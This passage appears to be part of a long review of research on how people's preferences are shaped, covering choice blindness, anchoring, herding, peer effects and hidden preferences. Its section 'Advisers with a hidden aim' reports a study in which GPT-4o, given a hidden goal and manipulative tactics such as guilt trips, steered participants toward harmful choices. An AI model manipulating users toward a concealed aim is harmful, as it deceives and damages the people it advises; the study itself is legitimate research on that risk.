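In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested whether such changes last by waiting to tell people about the trick. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, a tablet moved two of each person's answers about Swedish politics to the other side of a 100-point scale. Half the participants only had to confirm the displayed answers, and the rest also had to give reasons for them. Everybody rated the same issues on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

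Participants corrected about half of the altered answers, and their opinions on those questions hardly changed, but their opinions shifted substantially where they accepted the altered answer. In the two experiments combined, the shift after a few minutes was about 20 points among people who had only confirmed the answer and 30 among those who had also defended it. A week later, it was still about 10 and 20 points. In the first experiment, participants had switched sides after a week on 41% of the answers they had accepted, compared with 12% of the unaltered answers.

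These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they held less confidently, and such opinions may be easier to move. A fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, accepted or not, because they were chosen at random. This also allows for regression to the mean. On that comparison, the trick moved opinions by 12 or 13 points at first. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other.

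The same comparison weakens the finding about reasons. Across all the altered answers, having to give reasons added only about 3 points to the shift, which was not distinguishable from zero in either experiment. People who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the altered answers, so the ones they left uncorrected may have concerned weaker opinions. That would make arguing for a false answer look more persuasive than it is.

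Planted tastes may fade faster. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment with faces on a computer in Singapore. Later the same day, participants still rated the faces they had chosen above the ones they had rejected, but the gap was smaller for swapped pairs (0.38 standard deviations) than for pairs they had chosen between without explaining why (0.68). About two weeks later the gaps were 0.55 and 0.54, so the effect of the swap had disappeared.

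People may accept and defend a change to their answers without changing their wider preferences. Before the American election of 2016, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, had people compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage, and secretly moved many of the answers towards the middle. In New York, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed. When the researchers told them that most of their answers were "open-minded", 94% explained why. One who had heavily favoured Trump said they stood for neither candidate. Yet the group rated the candidates' competence just as far apart as a control group did. In a larger online version, participants corrected 41% of the changes, and supporters of Clinton and Trump were equally likely to accept them. Their overall view of the candidates again didn't change.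 "Open-minded" is also a compliment, and people might have resisted being called wishy-washy.

### Blindness or silence

An attempt to repeat the Swedish election study in Argentina got a different result. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, had magicians question 56 people on the streets of Buenos Aires in the week before the 2015 presidential run-off. Participants detected 40% of the altered answers they discussed, so most went unnoticed, as in Sweden. But nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other one. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% changed their voting intention after the trick and 3.9% did so without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

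People on the street mostly said that they disliked the other party too much, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. About half of the Swedes whom the trick didn't sway had likewise mentioned their ideology or past votes. A vote based on loyalty or dislike doesn't depend on how 12 policy answers add up, so altering the answers doesn't change it. The online version was also less convincing than the Swedish original, because participants didn't add up their answers and only read that an algorithm had matched them with the other candidate.

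The online participants also rated their confidence in each answer shown to them. Their confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers they didn't correct, compared with 80 for genuine answers of similar strength. Of those who caught neither of their two altered answers, 60% were less confident in both of them than in their two genuine ones, compared with about one in six expected by chance. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. A simpler possibility is that some participants half noticed the change and didn't bother to correct it.

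*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a direct test of that possibility. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs in 30 pairs on a computer. For eight of the pairs, the computer later showed the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants pointed out 56% of these swaps. The researchers then revealed the trick and showed them all 30 pairs on a sheet. Participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned and wrongly picked only about 3% of the unswapped pairs. The ten people who had never mentioned a swap were complying, in the sense used for the earlier experiments on groups. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for choosing the pictures on the screen.

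When the researchers used faces instead, 23 people could identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. So most of the apparent blindness with easily distinguished photographs comes from people noticing swaps without saying so, but that may not be true with faces, because strangers' faces are hard to remember. The researchers also measured people's pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. Pupils widened at swaps that people hadn't mentioned and, with faces, even at swaps that people neither mentioned nor recognized later. Either those people noticed the swaps and forgot them, or pupils can react to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of. Eight swaps are also easier to notice than the three in the original experiment, where a suspicious participant would have had to accuse someone of cheating with cards.

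Silent noticing is a weaker explanation for the Swedish results after a week. Someone who knew that an answer wasn't hers had no obvious reason to move towards it later, unless she wanted the researchers to think her consistent. The results in *Self-delivered misinformation* are also hard to explain this way. When people had missed an alteration to their answers, they later misremembered 68% of those answers in the direction of the alteration. They misremembered only 19% of the answers that the experimenters had left alone.

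People can also disown a choice that was theirs. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences. So Mara could also be mistaken if she feels that her taste for lentils isn't her own.

### Orderly preferences from an arbitrary number

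In all these experiments, the planted answer conflicted with one the person had already given. An outside influence may be harder to notice when there is no earlier answer to conflict with. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this with prices. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The students had a reason to be honest because some of them would really have to buy.

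Students whose social security digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across six products, the correlation between digits and offers ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. The arbitrary number affected how much students would pay for every product, but they still ranked similar products sensibly. More than 95% offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one.

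In another experiment, the researchers played students an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the payment they would want for hearing it for different lengths of time. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. When students bid against one another in groups for the chance to be paid for listening, the bids within each group converged, but they still differed between groups that had started from different numbers. Anyone who studied a single group would have seen a settled market price, with no sign that it depended on the starting number.

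Other researchers have had mixed success repeating these results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found the effect again among Swedish students in 2010, though it was weaker in those who scored higher on a cognitive test. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random numbers barely influenced what people would pay for ordinary goods or accept for lotteries. Two years later Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that they couldn't distinguish from zero. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson replied that this result was compatible with the original. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides pooled studies of this kind and found an average correlation of a little under 0.3. By that estimate the arbitrary number explains less than a tenth of the variation in what people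 will pay, so the effect is probably real but weaker than it appeared in the keyboard prices.

Even a modest effect weakens coherence as a sign that a preference is genuine. Suppose seeing an unrelated number has led Mara to value a bowl of lentil stew at £9 instead of £5. She might then offer £6 for a small bowl and £11 for one with bread, and her prices would pass any test of consistency. The visitor could discover the influence only by comparing her with people who had seen other numbers, or by knowing what she would have offered before seeing the number.

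But the order of her prices may still reflect a real preference. The students preferred the keyboard to the trackball whatever their digits were, which is good evidence that the digits didn't produce the ranking. Coherence is therefore better evidence of a person's ranking, when that ranking survives changes in the starting point, than of how strongly she wants the things in it. The experiments also concerned prices that most people had never thought about, whereas someone who has bought lentils every week for a year knows roughly what they are worth to her.

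### Remembering an order as a choice

In 1994, the psychologists Julius Kuhl and Miguel Kazén studied a different mistake, in which people remember choosing a task that somebody else gave them. Kuhl and his collaborators call this self-infiltration. Participants imagine that they work in an office and look through a list of simple jobs, such as sorting letters or sharpening pencils. They choose some jobs themselves, and the experimenter, who plays the boss, assigns them others. The rest go unused. Later, in a surprise memory test, the participants have to say which jobs they chose.

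Some mistakes come from poor memory, so the researchers need a baseline. Suppose someone claims to have chosen 30% of the jobs the boss assigned and 20% of the jobs that neither she nor the boss picked. The difference of 10 percentage points measures self-infiltration.

Kuhl and Kazén found that people with what Kuhl calls a state orientation, who tend to dwell on failures and unpleasant situations, made more of these mistakes than people with an action orientation, who recover more quickly. State-oriented people were especially prone to claim they had chosen unattractive jobs that were assigned to them. In *Self-Infiltration* (2003), Nicola Baumann and Kuhl reported that they confused assigned and chosen jobs mainly when they were sad. Kuhl's explanation is that lingering bad feelings make it harder for people to consult their own wishes and needs, and so harder to check an instruction against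 them. If Mara is prone to brooding and had a miserable winter, she might sincerely tell the visitor that she volunteered for the meatless cooking rota when a housemate had put her on it.

A less interesting explanation is that participants could be mistaking familiarity for a memory of choosing. They have heard the boss name the assigned jobs and may have thought about doing them, so those jobs feel more familiar than the unused jobs, which nobody mentioned. Comparing the two therefore can't rule this explanation out. The effect of mood and personality is harder to explain this way, but sad or brooding people might pay less attention to who said what.

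Several later experiments supported the original finding, including one in 2009 that linked the mistake to the stress hormone cortisol. But Kuhl's own collaborators did most of this work, the samples were modest, and no unconnected group appears to have run a large preregistered replication. The evidence is also about memory, and someone who wrongly remembers choosing to sharpen pencils may still dislike doing it. The experiments therefore don't show that she has acquired the preference that would normally go with the choice.

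### Advisers with a hidden aim

The experimenters in these studies lied about a person's past or gave her a meaningless number, but most real manipulators talk to their targets. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss decisions with the language model GPT-4o. Some considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four from 1 to 10, exchanged at least ten messages with the AI, and rated the options again.

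The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the AI. The first had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden aim of getting the user to favour a particular harmful option, which earned it 100 points, while the good option earned none. The third had the same aim and a list of known manipulative tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| | Helpful AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
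|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful purchase | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Moved to a harmful way of coping | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases) | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional problems) | 3% | 8% | 10% |

The abstract's figures for purchases differ slightly, including 36% rather than 28% for the helpful AI, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people moved, though with purchases it seems to have made the AI's motives easier to notice. Most people in every group called their adviser helpful. The researchers never asked directly whether the adviser had a hidden motive, so more people may have been suspicious than said so.

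In purchase decisions, the manipulative AI, which had a hidden aim, moved about 33 percentage points more people to a harmful option than the helpful AI did. If everyone who moved to a harmful option with the helpful AI would also have done so with the manipulative one, nearly half of those who moved with the manipulative AI would have moved with the helpful one too. The experiment shows that the manipulation had an effect across the group, but not which people owed their new preference to it.

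It is also unclear how far these preferences were the participants' own. They answered for an imaginary user with a fixed budget and a fixed problem, didn't have to buy or do anything, and gave their second ratings straight after the conversation. People choosing a tracker for an imaginary stranger have fewer settled wishes that might conflict with an adviser's suggestions, and they may defer more readily than people spending their own money.

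## Field experiments and surveys on real crowds

People who pick songs, invest their savings or hang a flag outside their home have something of their own at stake, unlike people who choose a fitness tracker for an imaginary user. But the reflection problem makes it hard to tell whether they influence one another or were already alike. Several researchers have got around this problem by randomly varying what people in a real crowd can see of each other's choices.

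### The same songs in eight markets

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a music website that attracted 14,341 visitors, mostly from a website for teenagers. All the visitors saw the same 48 songs by unknown bands and could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

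Visitors who saw no download counts could not follow anyone else, so their choices show what this crowd downloads independently. The eight worlds repeat the process from scratch with the same songs and the same kind of crowd. If only taste mattered, each song would do about equally well in every world.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first showing the songs in random order on a grid and then in a list with the most downloaded at the top. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds.

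| | Grid in random order | List ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality without counts | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality with counts | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Difference in a song's share between two groups without counts | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Difference in a song's share between two worlds with counts | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. A song's place in the charts is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have chosen it on their own.

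In the ranked list, popular songs had both higher counts and better positions, so either could have influenced listeners. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, found that people clicked more on songs at the top of the list even when they saw no counts and the order was random. Mara might likewise eat more lentils because they are at the front of the fridge, whatever she thinks of the person who put them there.

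Krumme and colleagues also separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it after hearing it, and concluded that the counts affected only the first. If so, the crowd influenced which songs people heard but not how much they liked them. The evidence is limited. Among visitors who saw no counts, how often people tried a song was unrelated to how often they downloaded it after listening. That suggests an attractive title doesn't make people like a song, but it can't show how people respond to counts. A simulation in which counts affected only what people tried came close to the real inequality and unpredictability, but one in which counts also slightly affected liking might have come just as close.

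Even if they are right, influence over what people try can matter a lot. Mara's patient housemate let her judge for herself the arguments she heard, but he made sure she never heard the pig farmer's.

### Whether the better songs recover

In a 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts tested what happens when download counts are false. After an initial period, they inverted the ranking in two worlds, so the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count and the least popular appeared first with the highest. Later downloads added to these false counts. They concluded that false popularity became real for most songs, although the very best ones eventually recovered.

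van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the results and was more optimistic about the crowd. The 48 songs formed 24 pairs that had swapped counts, and in 20 of those pairs the swap had favoured the song that fewer people chose without counts. In all 20, the worse song's lead shrank. Among the second half of the visitors who came after the swap, the song that had been first beat the one that had been last by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended while many of the better songs were still catching up.

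This is because a false lead lasts only if it makes later people choose the worse option at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 20% of people would choose lentil stew over beef stew if they saw nobody else's choice, but by chance 80% of the first hundred diners choose lentils. If later diners go halfway between their own tastes and the crowd's choices, about 50% of the next hundred choose lentils. That brings the overall share down to 65%, so only about 42% of the diners after them choose lentils, and the share keeps falling towards 20%. If an 80% majority instead led 90% of later diners to choose lentils, the false lead would last.

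In the original experiment, too, popularity moved closer to what people chose without seeing counts. The two rankings matched more closely in the second half of the downloads than in the first in all eight worlds with the grid and in seven of the eight with the list. Van de Rijt then ran a longer online experiment with seven choices between pairs of pictures, pieces of music, texts and other things. In every trial, the option that most people preferred on their own ended up ahead, even though the other option had started with false popularity.

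False ratings seem to help bad options least when people can easily judge quality for themselves. Van de Rijt describes a wine tasting in which Robb Willer and colleagues gave people three samples of the same wine, one tainted with vinegar, along with false ratings from four earlier tasters. The ratings put the tainted sample above an untainted one, but only about 17% of people agreed.

These results are evidence against explaining every dubious bestseller as herding. But van de Rijt defines the better option as the one most people choose independently, so a crowd that corrects itself recovers the majority's preference. Someone in the 20% who prefer lentils may still order beef because most other diners do, and you couldn't tell from the final totals. Real markets can also make unpopular options hard to find. If shops stop stocking a song or stew that few people buy, nobody can rediscover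 it there.

### A false first vote

In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor published *Social influence bias*, an experiment on a news website where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers gave randomly chosen new comments a false up-vote or down-vote and left others alone. The next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment with a false up-vote than an untouched one, and the comments with false up-votes had final scores 25% higher on average. False down-votes led some readers to vote the comment down and others to vote it up, and the two effects cancelled out.

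A comment's score can rise because more people vote on it, even if readers don't think better of it. Suppose ten people would normally vote, six up and four down, for a score of 2. If the false vote draws attention, fifteen people might vote in the same proportions, nine up and six down, and the score rises to 3 without anyone changing their mind. If instead the same ten people vote but one switches from down to up, the score rises to 4.

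To separate these possibilities, the researchers followed the same users over time. According to Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the false votes attracted more voters, but there was little evidence that they attracted people more inclined to vote favourably. Within groups of similar users, the proportion of up-votes changed, so at least part of the effect came from a change of opinion. These quick votes don't show whether a reader who approved of a comment would still like it a week later.

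Readers' response to down-votes suggests that people don't copy whatever they see. They may dislike unfair criticism more than unearned praise. In MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the sociologist Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiments, offered another explanation, that this website's readers may have been inclined to vote favourably in general. Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business and culture but not economics or IT, and the researchers couldn't say why.

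The effect of early support may fade sooner when people have to spend money. Van de Rijt and colleagues gave randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter zero, one or four donations. Projects given four donations later attracted about eight times as many further donations as projects given none. They attracted less than twice as many as projects given one, and that smaller difference could have been due to chance. The early donations had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goals.

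### Learning from a friend or wanting what the friend has

An investor may copy a friend's purchase because he thinks the friend knows something, which economists call social learning. Or he may want the investment more because his friend owns it, perhaps so that they can discuss it or so that he doesn't end up poorer than his friend. Economists call this social utility. A friend's purchase normally creates both motives, because the friend has chosen the investment and now owns it.

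In *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (2014), Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues used a lottery to separate choosing an investment from owning it. A Brazilian brokerage working with them offered a new investment to 150 pairs of friends or relatives. The minimum was 2,000 reais, then over $1,000 and about half of the median investor's monthly income. A broker telephoned one member of each pair and said that supplies were limited, so a computer would decide at random whether a purchase went through. As a result, half of the people who wanted the investment didn't get it.

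The broker called the other member of the pair later the same day. If the first member had wanted to buy, a second random draw determined whether the broker mentioned this and the lottery result.

| What the second investor heard | Chose to buy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the first investor | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| The first wanted to buy but lost the lottery | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| The first wanted to buy and won | 26 of 28 (93%) |

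The first row shows the share of people who wanted the investment when told nothing about their friend. People in the second row knew that their friend liked the investment but didn't own it, so the rise of 29 percentage points measures learning. People in the third row knew that their friend both liked it and owned it, so the further rise of 22 points measures social utility.

Other results fit this interpretation. Learning that a friend had wanted to buy made almost no difference to investors who thought they knew a lot about finance, but raised purchases by 58 percentage points among the others. In a survey later that year, 60% of those who had bought after hearing that their friend owned the investment said that wanting the same return was a significant reason, and 44% mentioned being able to talk about it with the friend. The questions named these motives, though, so they may have suggested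 the answers.

The experiment also tested whether friends made similar choices because they had similar tastes. Among people who heard nothing about their friend's choice, about 39% chose to buy when the friend had declined, compared with 42% when the friend had wanted to buy. Shared taste therefore seems to have played little part.

The groups were small, and two more refusals in the last row would have cut the 22-point difference to 15. The lottery may also have made some people feel bad about getting something their friend had wanted but not won, which would have lowered purchases in the second row and made social utility look larger. 74% of those whose friend won said the friend's choice had improved their opinion of the investment, compared with 57% of those whose friend lost. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, some of the apparent social utility was learning.

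The visitor could try something similar in a restaurant that is running out of lentil stew and draws lots for the last bowls. If Mara orders the stew after hearing that a housemate asked for it but lost the draw and got beef, she may be trusting his judgement. If she orders it only when he will be eating it too, she probably wants to share a meal. Neither motive requires her to seek his approval. Wanting to eat the same food as a friend can be as much her own preference as wanting lentils, but it doesn't show how much she likes lentils.

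### Preferences that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran popularized the term "preference falsification" in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Kuran argued that people weigh what they privately want against the risk of saying so, which depends on how many others are saying it. Public opinion can therefore look stable for years and then change very quickly, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

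Suppose all six people in a house secretly want bacon back. Two would say so if one other person had, and the other four would need to hear from two, three, four and five people respectively. At first nobody speaks. Then one of the first two has a bad week and speaks up anyway. The other joins her, which is enough for the third, and soon all six have admitted it. If the third person had needed to hear from three others, only two people would have spoken. A visitor would hear very different things in these two cases, even though the private preferences are the same.

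Asking people in private, as in laboratory experiments on conformity, works only if they believe their answers are private. A list experiment protects them better because nobody has to answer the sensitive question directly. Suppose a vegetarian housing cooperative with 20 residents wants to know how many would like to allow meat in the kitchen. Ten residents, chosen at random, see three proposals: a bicycle shed, later quiet hours and a cat. The other ten see the same three plus allowing meat. Each resident reports only how many proposals they support.

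If the first ten residents report a total of 14 and the second ten a total of 18, the averages are 1.4 and 1.8. The groups should support the first three proposals about equally, so the extra 0.4 implies that about 40% want to allow meat. If only 10% say so when asked directly, the difference suggests that another 30% are hiding it. But ten people per group is far too few. If one resident in the first group had supported two more proposals, the estimate would have dropped to 20%.

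The method can also fail when a resident supports all four proposals, because answering "four" reveals that she wants meat. If she says "three" instead, the estimate will be too low. When the sensitive item is support for a ruler, answering "zero" reveals that a person doesn't support the ruler, so people who support nothing on the list may say "one" and make the ruler look more popular. Adding an item can also change how people count the others. For example, a very popular leader can make the other politicians on the list look worse, which lowers the total and therefore the estimate. Researchers call this error artificial deflation.

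In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used list experiments from early 2015 to estimate that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, less than 10 points below the figure from direct questions. They found little sign that people had avoided answering "zero", and extra lists with harmless items suggested that the method itself slightly lowered the estimates. Most reported support therefore seemed sincere. When they repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, the list estimates were 10 to 20 points below ordinary polls. But the harmless lists again produced estimates that were too low, so it was unclear how much of the difference came from fear.

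A list experiment estimates how many people in a group are hiding something, but it can't identify them or show how people formed the preferences they sincerely hold. Someone who likes a ruler because every television channel praises him can report that support honestly. That person may still have little to judge the ruler by, on Pettigrew's account, because their information was controlled.

### Saudi men and their neighbours

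People can also act against their preferences because they misjudge everybody else's. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold a view but believe that most others reject it. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, since it may be enough that nobody raises the subject.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men sat in groups of about 30 from the same area and knew half of their group on average. They answered anonymously on their phones, and 87% said yes. They also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the best guess, and about three quarters guessed too low.

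The men might have said yes only because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To check, the researchers used a list experiment in a national online survey of about 1,500 men. Support was 80% in the list experiment and 82% when the researchers asked directly, so these anonymous answers showed little sign of falsification. In another survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives misjudged other men's views by much more than men who discussed it often.

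The researchers then showed half of the men in Riyadh how many people in their group had really agreed. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that helps women find jobs. Of those who hadn't seen the true number, 23% chose the service, compared with about 32% of those who had. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. 6% of the informed men said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1% of the others. The study was too small to detect an effect on whether the wives had jobs, and the researchers lost touch with about a quarter of the men.

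Information also changed women's own choices. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or, for 20% more pay, interviewing them in shopping malls. When the company told some of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home, the share who chose the malls rose from 18% to 33%. Without this information, the women's choices were a poor guide to what they would choose if they knew what men thought.

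The researchers' main explanation is that the correction freed men to act on preferences they already had, which fits the large majority who supported women's work from the start. But learning that most of your neighbours approve of something can also change your mind or put new pressure on you to go along. Either could explain why sign-ups rose by about 11 points among the 65 men who had not originally supported women's work, although that group was too small to rule out chance. The researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again afterwards. Similarly, if Mara learned that all her housemates secretly wanted bacon and ordered some the next day, the visitor couldn't be sure whether she had wanted it all along, had changed her mind or was going along with the others.

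There is also a large gap between the 87% who agreed with the principle and the 32% who signed up even after the correction. A man can think women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to, and his wife may not want a job, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign of hypocrisy.

An undated study, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, found much the same underestimation among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. But the pattern differed markedly on questions about how women's work affects the family. People may therefore misjudge others' views on one part of an issue but not the rest.

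### Flags on balconies

Sometimes researchers can only observe behavior, not experiment on it. After 2012, many people in Barcelona who wanted Catalonia to vote on independence from Spain left Catalan flags hanging from their balconies. In *Field evidence of social influence in the expression of political preferences*, Parravano, Noguera and colleagues (2018) counted the flags in 276 electoral districts in July 2013 and compared the counts with how people had voted the year before.

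Supporters of a referendum seemed more likely to hang a flag in districts where more people shared their view. For every extra 10 percentage points of supporters in a district, the share of households with a flag rose by about 1 point. It would have risen by only 0.6 points if every supporter had been equally likely to hang one.

The researchers recorded the flags on 82 building fronts daily for about two weeks around Catalonia's national holiday that September, and twice more before the end of the year. The flags were closer together than in thousands of random arrangements. The researchers concluded that neighbours influenced one another, but they assumed that this affected whether people showed their support, not whether they supported independence. They also acknowledged that the pattern could have several causes. A neighbour's flag might make people less afraid to show their own, make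 them feel that they ought to join in, or remind them that they own one.

The pattern might not require influence. The researchers counted voters for five parties as supporters, although two of those parties were divided over independence. If strongly nationalist districts also had keener supporters, flags would be more common there even if nobody noticed their neighbours' balconies. Keen supporters might also choose to live in the same streets, or a local group might give flags to everyone in one building. A researcher could test for influence by offering free flags to randomly chosen households and counting the flags on the balconies next door.

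## Self-reports and the judgements of observers

The researchers in Barcelona counted flags without asking anybody why they had hung one. Asking is easier, and a doctor or a new friend would do it first. The visitor could ask Mara whether she avoids meat for her own reasons, or ask someone who has watched her all year.

### From pressure to enjoyment

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, ranks a person's reasons for acting by how far she experiences them as her own. If Mara avoids meat because her housemates would complain, her reason is external. If she avoids it because she would feel guilty, even at an airport, away from her housemates, the pressure comes from herself, which the theory calls introjection. Identification means that she avoids meat because she thinks doing so matters. (Kelman used the same word for going along with people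 to keep up a relationship.) Intrinsic motivation, at the far end of the scale, means that she enjoys eating this way. Many versions of the theory add integration just before it, for a value that also fits her other values. This is close to what coherence theorists look for.

Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) call an action controlled if it is compelled, whether by other people or by a force within the person. They count both compliance and defiance as controlled. On this account, Mara would be no freer if she ordered bacon only to show that the house hasn't changed her than if she ordered lentils to please it. That seems right, and a test that looked only for agreement with the group would miss that her choice of bacon was controlled.

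Ryan and Connell (1989), in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, asked children why they did things such as schoolwork. In four samples, reasons that were neighbours on the scale went together more than distant ones did. A child who worked to avoid feeling guilty, for example, was more likely to be working to avoid punishment as well than to be working for fun. Researchers rely on this ordering when they turn the four ratings into a single number, the relative autonomy index:

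index = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose the Mara who reasoned her way out of eating meat rates each kind of reason from 1 to 7. She gives 5 to enjoying the food, 7 to thinking it important not to hurt animals, 3 to guilt and 2 to what her housemates would say. Her index is 2 × 5 + 7 − 3 − 2 × 2 = 10, on a scale that runs from −18 to 18. Other Maras might answer like this:

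| | Intrinsic | Identified | Introjected | External | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Mara | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Drifting Mara | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Deceived Mara | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Reasoning Mara, if she still longed for bacon | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The deceived Mara scores highest, because she is convinced that avoiding meat matters for her headaches and feels no pressure. The index measures how a person experiences her reasons now, so a lie that she believes can only improve her score. It also ranks pleasure above conviction, which may be sensible in a study of whether children will keep up their homework but is odd as a measure of whose preference something is. Martin Luther, for example, acted from conviction at his hearing and presumably didn't enjoy it, so the index would rank his stand below something he did for pleasure.

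The drifting and reasoning Maras both score 10, but for different reasons, which illustrates a common complaint about putting motives on a single line. Someone who rates all four reasons 1 has hardly any motive, and someone who rates them all 7 has several strong ones, yet both score zero. In 2014 Emanuela Chemolli and Marylène Gagné analysed two questionnaires based on the theory and concluded that the kinds of motive behaved more like separate dimensions than like points on one line. Gagné later worked on a meta-analysis of 486 samples, led by Joshua Howard, which found that the motives did mostly fall in the predicted order. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because motives can have an order and still be worth reporting separately.

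### Goals that suit the person

Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being*, used the four kinds of reason to study goals. They called a goal self-concordant if it was consistent with the person's developing interests and core values. To measure this, they asked students to rate each kind of reason for pursuing each of their goals, then added the identified and intrinsic ratings and subtracted the introjected and external ones. With these equal weights, the tie above would break, and the reasoning Mara would score 7 and the drifting Mara 5, but the deceived Mara would still score highest, with 9.

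Sheldon and Elliot then followed the students. One sample of 169 Americans took part for three months and answered 25 questions about their happiness, including five about satisfaction with life. Another sample had 73 students. They found that students with more self-concordant goals kept up their efforts better and so were more likely to reach the goals. Reaching a goal also improved a student's well-being more if the goal was self-concordant. They traced this second effect to the daily experiences of autonomy, competence and closeness to others that students had accumulated while pursuing their goals. The model fitted three sets of data.

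If students' answers about their motives predict who will still be trying in December, those answers can't be just noise. But the students also reported their own effort and happiness, so part of the pattern could come from cheerful students answering every question positively. A student may also enjoy a goal because she is good at it, though Sheldon and Elliot found that students' confidence in their abilities didn't account for the results.

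The larger difficulty is that a planted goal can be self-concordant. Beth, who was given Ann's values by the neuroscientists, would say that she finds philosophy important and enjoyable. She would work hard at it, finish her book and be happier for it. Sheldon and Elliot's measure is a good guide to whether a goal suits a person as she is now, which someone choosing a career has good reason to care about, but it doesn't show how she became someone the goal suits.

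### Influences that people leave out

The scores also depend on people knowing their own reasons. Experiments on choice blindness and self-infiltration give reason to doubt this, since participants defended or claimed choices they had never made. In the older, classic case against self-reports, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that a person may fail to notice what influenced her, fail to notice that her response has changed, or notice both and miss the connection. Mara might not have noticed how seldom anyone in the house bought meat, or that she had gone off mince. Or she might know both and sincerely deny that they are related.

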